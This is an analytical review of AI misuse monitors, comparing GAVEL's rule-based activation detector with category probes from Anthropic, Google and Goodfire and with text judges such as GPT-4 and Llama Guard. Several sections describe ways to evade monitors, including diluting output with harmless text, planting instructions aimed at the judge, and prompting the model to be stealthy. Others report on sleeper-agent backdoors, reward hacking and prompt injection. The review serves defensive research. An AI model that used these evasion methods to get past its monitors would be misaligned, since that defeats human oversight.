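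The rule that the team tested for tax scams is looser than this procedure might suggest. It requires only a threat and a mention of tax, not a false human identity or a means of payment, so it can catch scams in which the model never mentions gift cards or pretends to be a person. It could also flag an accountant's chatbot that warns a client about fines for filing late, if the detector treats the warning as a threat, which the broad definition of "threaten" makes more likely.

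The team wrote another rule for a separate test on covert advertising in medical advice, and it shows how hard it is to keep to the recommended level of detail. The rule requires "healthcare", together with either "being deceptive" or "promoting", and either "build trust" or "role playing". "Being deceptive" seems about as broad as the "untruthfulness" datasets that the paper criticises. And because "promoting" can take its place, the rule doesn't require deception, so an honest clinic's chatbot that reassured patients and recommended the clinic's services would match it.

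### Rules that also describe honest work

Several of the nine rules have the same problem. A charity's newsletter that asks readers to click a link fits the phishing rule. A support agent for a real online shop may ask for an address, mention a payment app and tell the customer to click a button, which fully satisfies the online-shop rule. This rule had the highest false alarm rate of the nine in the ablation, at 14%, though its rate was 4% or less in other tests in the paper.

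A phishing email is wrong because the sender isn't who the email claims. A bank employee and a criminal could type exactly the same request for a message to the bank's customers, and the model would compute the same activations for both. No formula over those activations, however precisely worded, could distinguish the employee from the criminal. The operator would need to know something from outside the conversation, such as whether the user's account belongs to the bank.

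The election rule has the widest gap between its wording and its purpose. The team wanted to catch propaganda, but "create content AND electoral politics" also matches a neutral guide to the candidates. The rule might suit companies that want their chatbot to write nothing about elections, but it looks far too broad for anyone else.

A comparison in the paper suggests that the wording covers a lot of harmless conversation. Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the election conversations with and without the definitions behind GAVEL's rules. Adding the definitions raised the share of propaganda GPT-4 caught from 66% to 85%, but it also raised the share of harmless conversations GPT-4 flagged from 0% to 30%. GAVEL, using its election rule, flagged only 1% of the harmless conversations.

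GAVEL's detector must be applying a narrower definition of creating content, or of electoral politics, than GPT-4 inferred from the written definitions. Perhaps it responds to the writing of whole articles and posts, while the harmless conversations were mostly questions and answers. The narrower definition helped GAVEL in this test, but it means that the written rule doesn't fully determine what GAVEL will flag, which also depends on the excitation datasets and what the detector learned from them.

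That weakens the main reply in GAVEL to the charge that Boolean rules are too rigid. GAVEL argues that having to spell out a violation is a strength, because safety-critical settings need definitions that are transparent, exact and auditable. A rule is easier to inspect than the weights of a probe, and an auditor can see at once that the phishing rule ignores who is sending the email. But the formula doesn't show what the detector counts as "create content", so the auditor would have to test the detector on examples.

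The team's other reply is that users don't have to accept the rules as published. They can choose the ones that suit their policies, refine them, and generate new ones with the team's automated tool. This works well when the operator's situation makes the right choice clear. A company whose customers all write newsletters could drop "click/enter" from the phishing rule and keep the rest. A general-purpose chatbot serves newsletter writers and criminals through the same interface, so its operator would have to choose between wrongly flagging some newsletters and missing some phishing.

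### What a long window loses

The presence vector records which elements have appeared, but not their order or how they relate. Suppose a student asks a model for an essay on Irish immigration and later, in the same conversation, for a scene in which a gangster threatens a shopkeeper. The conversation then contains "create content", "ethnoracial identity" and "threaten", so the racism rule fires, although nobody has threatened anyone over ethnicity.

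Results from GateWatch's small learned rules suggest that this loss matters only for some tasks. Spanioli and David compared the rules with the full 16,000-feature probe on two groups of tasks. On 13 tasks where the answer depends on which concepts appear, such as spotting spam, the rules did better by 2.57 percentage points on average. On 11 tasks that depend on relations between sentences or concepts, such as recognising a paraphrase, they did worse by 5.58 points.

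The Boolean form doesn't seem to be the problem. When Spanioli and David gave the same few features to other kinds of classifier, the mean accuracy over all 24 tasks hardly changed. If the same holds for GAVEL, rewriting a formula won't help much where relations matter, because the presence vector has already discarded them. Spam is a reasonable stand-in for phishing, but recognizing a threat aimed at an ethnic group requires knowing how the threat and the group are related.

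A long window also accumulates errors. Suppose that the detector wrongly finds "threaten" in one harmless segment out of 1,000, and that each mistake is independent of the others. Over 500 segments, or about 2,500 tokens, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applies the same formula to monitors for AI agents that get several chances to raise an alarm during one task. A false alarm rate of 5% per chance becomes 40% over ten chances. Gao also gives limits that hold even if mistakes are not independent. The overall rate lies between the rate for a single chance and that rate times the number of chances. For the 500 segments, it is between 0.1%, if the mistakes always occur together, and 50%, if no conversation contains more than one. Real mistakes probably cluster, because a phrase that causes one false alarm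 is likely to recur, so 39% may be too high for this error rate.

Requiring two elements reduces false alarms, but it helps least in honest conversations about the rule's own subject, where help is most needed. In a conversation about cooking, the tax rule fires by mistake only if the detector wrongly finds both a threat and a mention of tax. If the errors are independent and occur at the same rate, the chance is 0.39 × 0.39, or about 15%. In an honest conversation about tax, "taxation" is correctly detected, so one mistaken threat is enough to trigger the rule, and the chance is 39%. An OR raises the chance further. Once a customer has discussed personal details and a payment app, a mistake on any of the seven directives triggers the online-shop rule, and the chance of at least one such mistake is 97% at this error rate.

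GAVEL's measured false alarm rates are mostly far below these figures, so its detector must either make such mistakes much less often or make them in clusters. If the mistakes were independent, they could occur in no more than about one in 50,000 segments to keep the chance of a mistake on any one element under 1% over 500 segments. The test dialogues had between 7 and 18 exchanges, and thresholds that work at that length could still produce many more false alarms for an assistant that someone talks to all day.

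The authors accept that a window over the whole conversation isn't ideal. They suggest that shorter or adaptive windows may capture context better, and leave this to future work. Shortening the window has drawbacks, though, as the tax email showed. Spanioli and David also found that looking across the whole text helps. Their mean accuracy rose from 77.1% to 79.3% when rules could use features that had fired anywhere in the text or at least twice, as well as those that fired at the last token.

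GAVEL could easily require an element to appear in at least two segments, which would reduce the 39% in the example to 9%. The reduction would be smaller if mistakes tended to occur together, and GAVEL would miss a scammer who made only one brief threat.

Averaging the detector's output over the whole conversation would work poorly, because a single threatening sentence among thousands of harmless tokens would barely change the average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on monitors for Google's Gemini models, reports that probes using a weighted average over tokens raised too many alarms on long texts. Its replacement takes the highest-scoring token, which is close to what GAVEL does. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a compromise that averages the scores over each short run of tokens and then takes the highest average. With runs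 of five, an isolated spike of 0.95 among values of 0.05 would average only 0.23, while a real threat scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 throughout would stay well above 0.5.

Rules about the order of events need a richer language. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, covers TemporalGuard, which turns the messages in a conversation into true-or-false statements and checks them against rules in past-time temporal logic. This is Boolean logic with added operators such as "previously" and "since". *CaMeLoT* (2026) mentions a similar system, Agent-C, which applies such constraints to the actions of AI agents. With GAVEL's elements, such a rule could require the threat to come after the demand for tax, with no change of subject in between. The student's essay and gangster scene would also pass if the racism rule had a similar condition and someone built an element for a change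 of subject. Only that new element would require retraining the detector, because the other changes all work on its output, but the team would have to set the thresholds again.

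## The case for probes trained on whole categories of misuse

To write a rule, someone has to decide in advance what a harm consists of. This is hard to do, and the election rule, for example, describes a neutral voter guide as well as it describes propaganda. Most people who build activation monitors instead train one probe on examples of the whole category. They only have to recognise propaganda, which is usually much easier than defining what it consists of.

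A category probe also has more information to work with. On Mistral-7B, GAVEL's detector reads 57,344 numbers for every token, but its rules use only 23 yes-or-no answers about the whole conversation. The rules can't use anything else in the activations, such as whether a threat is aimed at the ethnic group under discussion. A flexible enough probe could learn the equivalent of a GAVEL rule if that were the best way to separate its examples, but no formula over the 23 elements can recover a signal that none of them captures. Like any probe, though, a category probe may separate its examples by something that has little to do with the harm.

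Some experiments suggest that probes pick up signals nobody has named. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* describes linear probes trained on pairs of Python functions, one vulnerable and one fixed. On real vulnerabilities of types absent from the training data, the probes found signs that the same models missed when asked directly.

Anthropic reported a similar result in 2024 with "sleeper agents", models that it had trained to behave well until a hidden trigger made them pursue a dangerous goal. The company built its probe from generic pairs in which a model answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour, yet the probe predicted the behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. However, behaviour that researchers have trained into a model may be easier to detect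 than misconduct that arises by itself.

### From a difference of averages to a trained classifier

The simplest category monitor is a concept vector, the average activation on examples of the harm minus the average on harmless examples. If A⁺ is the set of activations from harmful examples and A⁻ the set from harmless ones, the vector is

v = (1/|A⁺|) × Σ h (over h in A⁺) − (1/|A⁻|) × Σ h (over h in A⁻).

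The monitor scores a new activation as a linear probe would, with the numbers in v as the weights.

In the earlier example, the concept vector happened to match the weights of a trained probe. Suppose instead that three phishing emails give the points (2, 0), (2, 4) and (2, 8), and three honest emails give (0, −1), (0, 2) and (0, 5). The averages are (2, 4) and (0, 2), so v is (2, 2). The phishing emails score 4, 12 and 20, and the honest ones score −2, 4 and 10. The point halfway between the averages, (1, 3), scores 8. With 8 as the threshold, the monitor misses the first phishing email and flags the last honest one.

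No other threshold separates the groups either, although the first number alone would separate them perfectly. The vector gives the second number as much weight as the first, even though the second, which might reflect something like the email's length, varies widely within both groups. Training penalizes a linear probe for every mistake, so the probe would learn to rely on the first number. With weights of 1 and 0 and a constant of −1, every phishing email scores 1 and every honest email scores −1.

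Concept vectors are still used because they need few examples and almost no computation. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built one from ten labelled pairs to detect regulatory violations. Its mean AUC over 20 regulatory domains was 0.952, compared with 0.966 for a small neural network trained on the same activations. But a model that only counted words reached 0.896, so much of the information both detectors needed was already in the choice of words.

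### Five methods that led up to the current probes

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes an emerging field that draws on cognitive neuroscience and studies concepts as patterns across many neurons. Researchers give a model contrasting inputs, such as honest and dishonest statements, and look for the direction in its activations that separates them. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides the work into representation reading, which finds a concept, and representation control, which uses it to change the model's behaviour.

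Circuit breakers belong to the second kind. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes further training that steers the model's internal states away from those that lead to harmful output, so the model can't usefully continue. The paper also tests the monitoring alternative, a probe that detects the harmful state and stops the model.

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST, which uses one vector to represent a condition, such as a request for help with a crime, and another to represent refusing. As *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) explains, CAST uses cosine similarity to measure how closely the direction of the model's current state matches that of the condition vector. If the similarity is above a threshold, CAST adds the refusal vector at every later step. It checks the condition only while the model reads the prompt,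 so it can't react to anything the model writes in its reply. The CAST paper warns that results are very sensitive to settings such as the threshold, which fits the method's trouble in the GAVEL team's test.

*JBShield* (2025) defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training. It looks for two concepts, one for toxic content and one for the jailbreak itself, and treats a prompt that activates both as an attack. It then strengthens the toxic concept, so that the model recognises the request as harmful, and weakens the jailbreak concept. Removing either adjustment raised the average share of successful attacks to 12% or 13%. Requiring both concepts resembles a GAVEL rule that joins two concepts with AND, although JBShield's concepts are very broad.

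RepBending, like circuit breakers, alters the model itself. According to *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025), one part of its training penalty keeps the model's activations close to those for safe text, and another pushes them away from those for unsafe text. Either method makes the model harder to misuse, but gives the operator no alarms to review unless a separate monitor produces them.

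### Anthropic's probe as a first filter

In January 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a detailed account of category probes for their commercial models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for stopping people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Reducing computation was a large part of the motivation for using probes. The previous system used separate language models to check each prompt and each reply, which added 23.7% to the computation, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). A probe avoids almost all of this extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion.

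Their probe concatenates the activations from all layers, as GAVEL does with its band of 14 layers, and computes one weighted sum. Training it was awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to classify the exchange as the reply appears. Two conversations might open with the same innocent chemistry question before one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for that opening up in one conversation and down in the other, so the score would settle at a probability near 0.5.

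The team's solution was to average the scores over the last 16 tokens and give each position t a weight in the training penalty of

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_u/τ),

where z_t is the averaged score at that position, the sum runs over all positions u, and τ controls how concentrated the weights are. The team set τ to 1. If a conversation had only three positions, with scores of −2, 0 and 2, their weights would be 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation brings a heavy penalty. GAVEL avoids the problem by training on short texts that each express one element, but its detector never trains on a whole scam.

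Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people whose job is to attack a system to find its weaknesses. They set every monitor's threshold to refuse 0.1% of a large collection of chatbot conversations. The probe did better than the smaller of two text classifiers and almost as well as the larger, which Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is the fault GAVEL would predict.

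The probe and the larger text classifier worked better together than either did alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. Both had learned from the same kind of data, so the improvement is good evidence that activations contain useful information that a text classifier misses.

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a text classifier, and a weighted sum of the two scores decides the outcome. Anthropic ran it on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025, in a "shadow" test alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The probe can be oversensitive because the second check clears about 99% of what it escalates. If an operator used the probe alone to end conversations, at the same threshold, it would interrupt about one in eighteen exchanges.

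The probe's clearest benefit is that it reduces computation. The final system, which uses a probe, needs 3.5% of the previous system's extra computation, while a similar two-stage system without a probe needs 27.8%. The final system's refusal rate was slightly higher, at 0.050% against 0.036%. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 attempts on the version without a probe. At the rate for the version without a probe, they would have found one or two in 198,000 attempts, so the counts are too small to show that the probe made the system safer.

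### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes the user's prompt, but don't monitor the reply. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* says the work informed the probes Google now runs in its public Gemini products.

Cyberattack misuse is hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask for very similar things. The team therefore trained and tested on harmless security questions that experts had written or checked, such as how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe the team selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge model.

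| | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Selected probe | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged: ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Flagged: harmless long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks spread over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: attacks inside long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

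The simple probe is almost useless on long prompts because averaging dilutes the signal from a single harmful request. The selected probe uses the highest weighted average over any run of ten tokens. It didn't need long prompts in training, and training on them took 22 times the resources. Both probes still miss far more attacks than the judge model when the attacks are spread over several messages. GAVEL's long window is meant for this kind of misuse.

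Google's team chose its thresholds by weighting each kind of mistake. False alarms on unrelated prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. Google would therefore accept a two-point rise in wrongly flagged security questions to reduce missed attacks by one point. The GAVEL team made closely related harmless conversations its main test of precision, whereas Google gives errors on them the least weight. Either choice can make sense, depending on who uses the system, but a company that sells an assistant to security professionals couldn't accept Google's weights.

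As at Anthropic, the best results came from adding a second stage. The probe classifies the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. The combination made fewer errors than either alone and cost about a fiftieth as much as sending everything to Gemini, although the margins of error are wide.

People can still evade these monitors. DeepMind says its techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and Anthropic's red-teamers found one serious weakness after 30 hours.

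### Three more uses from Google

*AASE* (Activation-based AI Safety Enforcement), a Google preprint dated 24 March 2026, applies category probes more widely. It has three parts. Activation Fingerprinting detects harmful content. Agent Action Gating defends AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Activation Policy Compliance checks whether a conversation breaks a company's own policy, which is also one of GAVEL's main intended uses.

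All three train on pairs that isolate the safety-relevant difference from topic and style, much as Abdelwahab's team did for single concepts. *AASE* reports AUCs between 0.97 and 1.00 on three company policies, which is evidence against the idea that category probes suit only broad harms like "cybercrime".

The probes detected all 262 prompt injection attacks on each of seven models, but this result is less impressive than it looks because the AUC was as low as 0.88. At that AUC, a randomly chosen harmless case outscores a randomly chosen attack 12% of the time. If both figures come from the same data, a threshold low enough to catch every attack must flag at least 12% of the harmless cases.

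### Probes for a model's own misconduct

A category probe seems most attractive when nobody can list the forms a harm might take. Reward hacking, the subject of *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, is a fault of this kind. A model reward hacks when it gets credit for a task without doing what people wanted, for example by copying the answer key, and it can do this without a user asking. Goodfire tested three capable open models on three sets of agent tasks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the task.

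Its researchers computed a concept vector from simple made-up coding examples. To see what the vector represented, they searched for ordinary internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described a map-making program that cheated by hiding information in its images. Neither passage is about a coding task, so the vector seems to represent something much more general than the examples it came from.

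Goodfire then built probes to detect this signal. It says the probes catch cases that judge models miss when reading the model's written reasoning, and that they work well beyond their training data. An operator could use the probes to pause a training run, or to find and repair tasks that encourage cheating. GAVEL could have one element for recognising a hidden test and another for copying a remembered answer, but a rule that combined them would miss new ways to cheat.

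It is harder to establish whether such a probe detects the misconduct itself or only a situation that tempts the model to misbehave. Fomin, David and LeVi tested three ways of predicting harmful text or actions from a model's internals before they happened, and all three gave negative results (*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*). The methods could pick up features of the prompt or the situation without identifying what the model was about to do. When models cheat in most attempts at a task, a probe that only recognised the task would look accurate. The fairest test would check whether the probe can distinguish honest from dishonest attempts at the same task.

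### Choosing better harmless examples

GAVEL's main objection to category probes is that they flag harmless conversations about the same subject as the misuse. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) found a severe form of this problem. Schwarz computed concept vectors for five models from 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests. The main test used 70 pairs of requests on matching topics. For example, analysing a malicious program after an attack and adapting one for a new attack involve much the same vocabulary.

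The probes' AUC was at least 0.996 for every model on the broad data. On the matched pairs it fell to between 0.70 and 0.86, and the probes blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless requests. Yet the harmful request scored higher in 83% to 93% of the pairs. The probes did distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the topic affected the scores more. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 6 and its harmless partner 5, while a harmful request about fraud scores 3 and its harmless partner 2. Any threshold that catches both harmful requests also flags the harmless request about malware.

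More flexible classifiers trained on the same broad data blocked fewer harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Training on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models Schwarz tried it on.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, greatly improved probes by changing only the training data. Standard probes flagged 41% to 80% of conversations that contained no injection. The rate fell to between 4% and 27% when the researchers added copies of the same conversations without the attack, along with harmless text formatted like an attack. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% before. In applications missing from the training data, false alarms stayed low, but the detection rate depended on the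 model and the threshold.

These results are a good answer to the complaint that category probes are imprecise. Much of the imprecision comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones on other topics. GAVEL's detector trains without harmless conversations, but these probes improved when trained with harmless conversations on the same topics as the harmful ones. Someone has to find or write those conversations for each category, though, and a false alarm rate of 27% is tolerable only if a second check follows.

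### Readable reasons and quick changes

Even an accurate category probe provides no explanation beyond a label such as "phishing", but Rozenfeld and colleagues want auditors to see which definition a conversation has met.

In a two-stage system, the judge model in the second stage could write an explanation of its verdict. This wouldn't explain the probe's verdict, but it may be enough for a person deciding whether to suspend an account. Goodfire's search for text that activates a vector offers an explanation of the probe as a whole, rather than of a single verdict. An operator could also run GAVEL's element detector only on flagged conversations, to describe what they contain without using GAVEL's rules to choose which ones to flag.

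Companies can publish the policy that their classifiers are meant to enforce. Anthropic did this for the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, without specifying whether they read activations. The policy lists prohibited uses such as developing ransomware, "dual use" activities that help both attackers and defenders, and benign uses such as managing software updates. This list describes what the company intends in much more detail than a GAVEL formula does. But Anthropic designed the classifiers to block some benign requests as a safety margin, so a user can't tell from the list whether a particular refusal was a mistake.

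The other weak point of category probes is that changing a policy requires new examples and retraining. Retraining takes little compute, and it may need very few examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty with between one and ten examples of each. Adding many harmless examples (1,750 for spam) raised the AUC by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of positive and harmless examples. Having a language model write variations on the real examples helped about as much as doubling their number, but too many variations made the probes worse. The researchers point out that spam is an easy concept for a modern model. A subtle company policy might need far more examples.

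Sadhu and colleagues found that giving a ready-made detector a new written rule, which would be quicker still, doesn't work with the fast detectors they tested. In one example, a company keeps personal data for 400 days when the limit is 90. A detector correctly flagged the case, but still flagged it after the researchers replaced the rule with an unrelated one or removed it. Language models that reasoned step by step did better. The concept vector was no better than chance when the researchers built it from safety data and tested it on compliance cases, or the other way round, so each family of policies needs its own examples.

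Adding an instruction for the monitored model can improve a probe, but that doesn't let the operator choose the policy either. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes using a separate branch of the computation to process a 29-token request to classify the user's message, then reading the activations at the end of the request. This improved detection of malicious messages, but most of the gain in ranking came from the question-and-answer format and appeared even with meaningless labels. Naming the real classes, "malicious" and "benign", mainly helped at low false positive rates.

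Editing a GAVEL rule changes the verdict, because ordinary software applies the formula. But an edit can express only what the elements allow, and none of the 23 elements could compare 400 days with 90. This flexibility may not matter much for weapons and cyberattacks, where policies change slowly and large companies can pay for thousands of examples. It matters more to a smaller company with an unusual policy and few recorded violations, if someone has already built the elements the company needs.

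## The case for reading the text, and the problem of disguised misuse

A small company with an unusual policy can also write the policy down and have a language model check conversations against it. This requires neither cognitive elements nor recorded violations, and it works even if the company rents its chatbot and has no access to the activations. The monitor keeps working if the company switches to a different chatbot, and the company can adopt a better judge model without changing the policy.

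A judge model can also use facts from outside the conversation. The operator can add a sentence to the judge's instructions saying who owns the account, so that the judge can distinguish a bank employee from a criminal who asks for the same email.

### Moderation classifiers

Many text monitors are moderation classifiers, which sort text into fixed categories of harm. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how developers train classifiers like those in the company's moderation tool. People collect thousands of harmful and harmless examples under a written policy, and the classifier learns to tell them apart. The classifier isn't given the policy itself, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes, as they do with a category probe.

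Meta's Llama Guard 3 is a full language model, which *ExpGuard* (2026) describes as a version of Llama 3.1 with further training. It reads a prompt or a reply, writes whether the content is safe or unsafe, and names the categories that unsafe content violates. Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, is narrower and scores text for toxicity.

Fixed categories work well only for the harms they cover. In the GAVEL team's tests, OpenAI's moderation tool caught 99% of the racist conversations and all of the anti-LGBTQ ones, but none of the election propaganda and none of the three kinds of scam. These results are weak evidence about text monitoring in general, since the tool's categories are harms such as hate and self-harm.

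Llama Guard 4 did much better than OpenAI's tool and Perspective. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.93 over the nine kinds of misuse, compared with 0.69 for OpenAI's tool and 0.55 for Perspective. GAVEL averaged 0.96, but on tax scams Llama Guard scored 0.99 and GAVEL scored 0.92. Rozenfeld and colleagues say that moderation tools miss many harms, especially scams and psychological harms, but their figures for Llama Guard mostly contradict this.

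Some of the Llama Guard figures are also inconsistent with each other. On delusions, a balanced accuracy of 0.86 and an FPR of 0.01 imply a TPR of 0.73, so 73% of the violations score above the threshold and 99% of the harmless conversations score below it. If we pair every violation with every harmless conversation, the violation scores higher in at least 0.73 × 0.99, or 72%, of the pairs. The AUC must therefore be at least 0.72, but the paper reports 0.62, which can't come from the same scores as the other two figures.

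Researchers can repeat the Perspective comparison only until 31 December 2026, the service's last day according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw explains that demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has improved. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure for researchers.

### Judge models that read the policy

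OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a judge model for moderation that anyone can download. It takes a written policy and the content to check, then returns its step-by-step reasoning and a verdict. A games forum could use it to find posts about cheating and change what counts as cheating by editing the policy.

OpenAI developed the approach for its own products, in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out the relevant content and Safety Reasoner then reviews it, much like the two-stage systems that use probes. Even so, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computation in some recent launches. The company says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

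One of OpenAI's tests gives the models several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the verdict is right on every policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports scores of 46% for the larger model and 52% for Safety Reasoner. A judge can score this low even if it is usually right on each policy. If it was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent mistakes, it would get all seven right only 48% of the time. Still, the scores suggest that a company shouldn't give one judge a long list of policies and expect every verdict to be right.

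The written explanation is an advantage over a probe's bare score, and it can contain much more detail than the output of a GAVEL rule, which only lists the elements detected. But it doesn't always accurately describe how the model reached its verdict. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content, such as wording that doesn't match the policy it was given.

Sadhu and colleagues found a subtler problem in Latent Policy Guard, a fast detector that reads a written policy. It correctly located the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when they replaced that clause with one permitting the behaviour. An auditor who saw the citation would naturally assume that the clause had determined the verdict. GAVEL's explanations are cruder, but the formula it displays does produce the verdict.

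### How reliable current text monitors are

The quality of a judge depends heavily on which model the operator picks. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as judges on 1,505 pairs of responses, each with a good and a bad response to the same task. The share of bad responses that a judge missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Judges that missed fewer tended to raise more false alarms.

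The judges were best at catching open safety violations. They often missed cases where a hint in the prompt had swayed a model towards a wrong answer. When asked to quote their evidence, they missed fewer open violations but raised far more false alarms, perhaps because needing a quote led them to flag harmless text.

Training a judge on one kind of misbehaviour didn't help much with others. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to detect unsafe code, and the share it missed fell from 59% to zero. But after this training it missed 86% of the cases in which a model had exploited a loophole in a coding task. Category probes have the same weakness when the harm changes, so this isn't a reason to prefer them to a judge.

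Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten moderation classifiers on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate classifier overall was right on 85% of them, but its accuracy fell from 91% on prompts from public collections to 34% on prompts written for the study. Young suspects some classifiers had seen the public prompts in training. The new prompts may also have been harder, and almost all of them were harmful, so a lenient classifier would do badly on them anyway. Another classifier's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, which suggests the new prompts weren't impossibly hard.

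Text monitors can also work while a model is still writing. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues raised an alarm when a score from an external model crossed a carefully set threshold. This method did about as well as more elaborate statistical methods on mathematical reasoning and red-teaming data.

### GAVEL against GPT-4

Rozenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and told it what to look for in each kind of misuse. The table gives the true positive rate for ordinary conversations and for three disguises. Each cell lists GAVEL's rate first and GPT-4's second.

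| Misuse | Plain | Diluted with harmless text | Instructions aimed at the judge | Model told to be stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.95 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 0.55 | 0.96 / 0.55 | 0.96 / 0.91 |
| SQL injection | 0.89 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.49 | 0.89 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Delusions | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.12 | 0.87 / 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.56 |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.35 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.66 |
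| Election propaganda | 0.99 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.15 | 0.99 / 0.63 | 1.00 / 0.85 |
| Racism | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.16 | 0.99 / 0.91 | 0.98 / 0.87 |
| Tax scam | 0.86 / 0.96 | 0.86 / 0.00 | 0.86 / 0.28 | 0.71 / 0.91 |
| Romance scam | 1.00 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.24 | 1.00 / 0.48 | 0.97 / 0.92 |
| Online-shop scam | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.01 | 0.90 / 0.12 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| Mean | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.23 | 0.94 / 0.56 | 0.95 / 0.84 |

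GPT-4 and GAVEL performed about equally well on plain conversations. GPT-4 did better on tax scams and SQL injection, and GAVEL did better on election propaganda. GPT-4 was arguably the better monitor without the definitions behind GAVEL's rules. Its mean TPR was then 0.92, and it raised no false alarms in eight of the nine categories and flagged 1% of the harmless conversations in the ninth. With the definitions, it flagged about 6% of harmless conversations on average, mostly because the election rule was loosely worded, while GAVEL flagged about 1%.

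The disguises make a large difference, but the team's threat model matters for interpreting this. It assumes that the attacker has software to remove the disguise from the model's output before the victim sees it, so the attack succeeds if the model produces the harmful text at all, however much harmless text surrounds it. This is realistic for an automated scam but less relevant to a person typing requests into a chatbot, who has little need to disguise the model's reply.

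### Why dilution and hijacking hardly affect GAVEL

GAVEL scored almost the same on the first two disguises as on plain conversations. Its window covered the whole conversation and none of its rules used NOT, so adding harmless text could never switch a rule off. The added text could help the attacker only by changing how the model represented the harmful passages, and the results suggest that it changed them very little.

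GAVEL also takes no instructions, so an attacker can't give it new ones. A judge model can mistake the attacker's text for its own instructions, because it reads both in the same way.

These two tests are good evidence that GAVEL resists attacks that work on a simple judge. They are weaker evidence for the team's claim that activations reveal something the text conceals. A text classifier that checked each message separately, and raised an alarm if any was harmful, would resist dilution for much the same reason as GAVEL, but the team didn't test one. It also reported only true positive rates for the disguised conversations, so we don't know how so much extra text affects false alarms.

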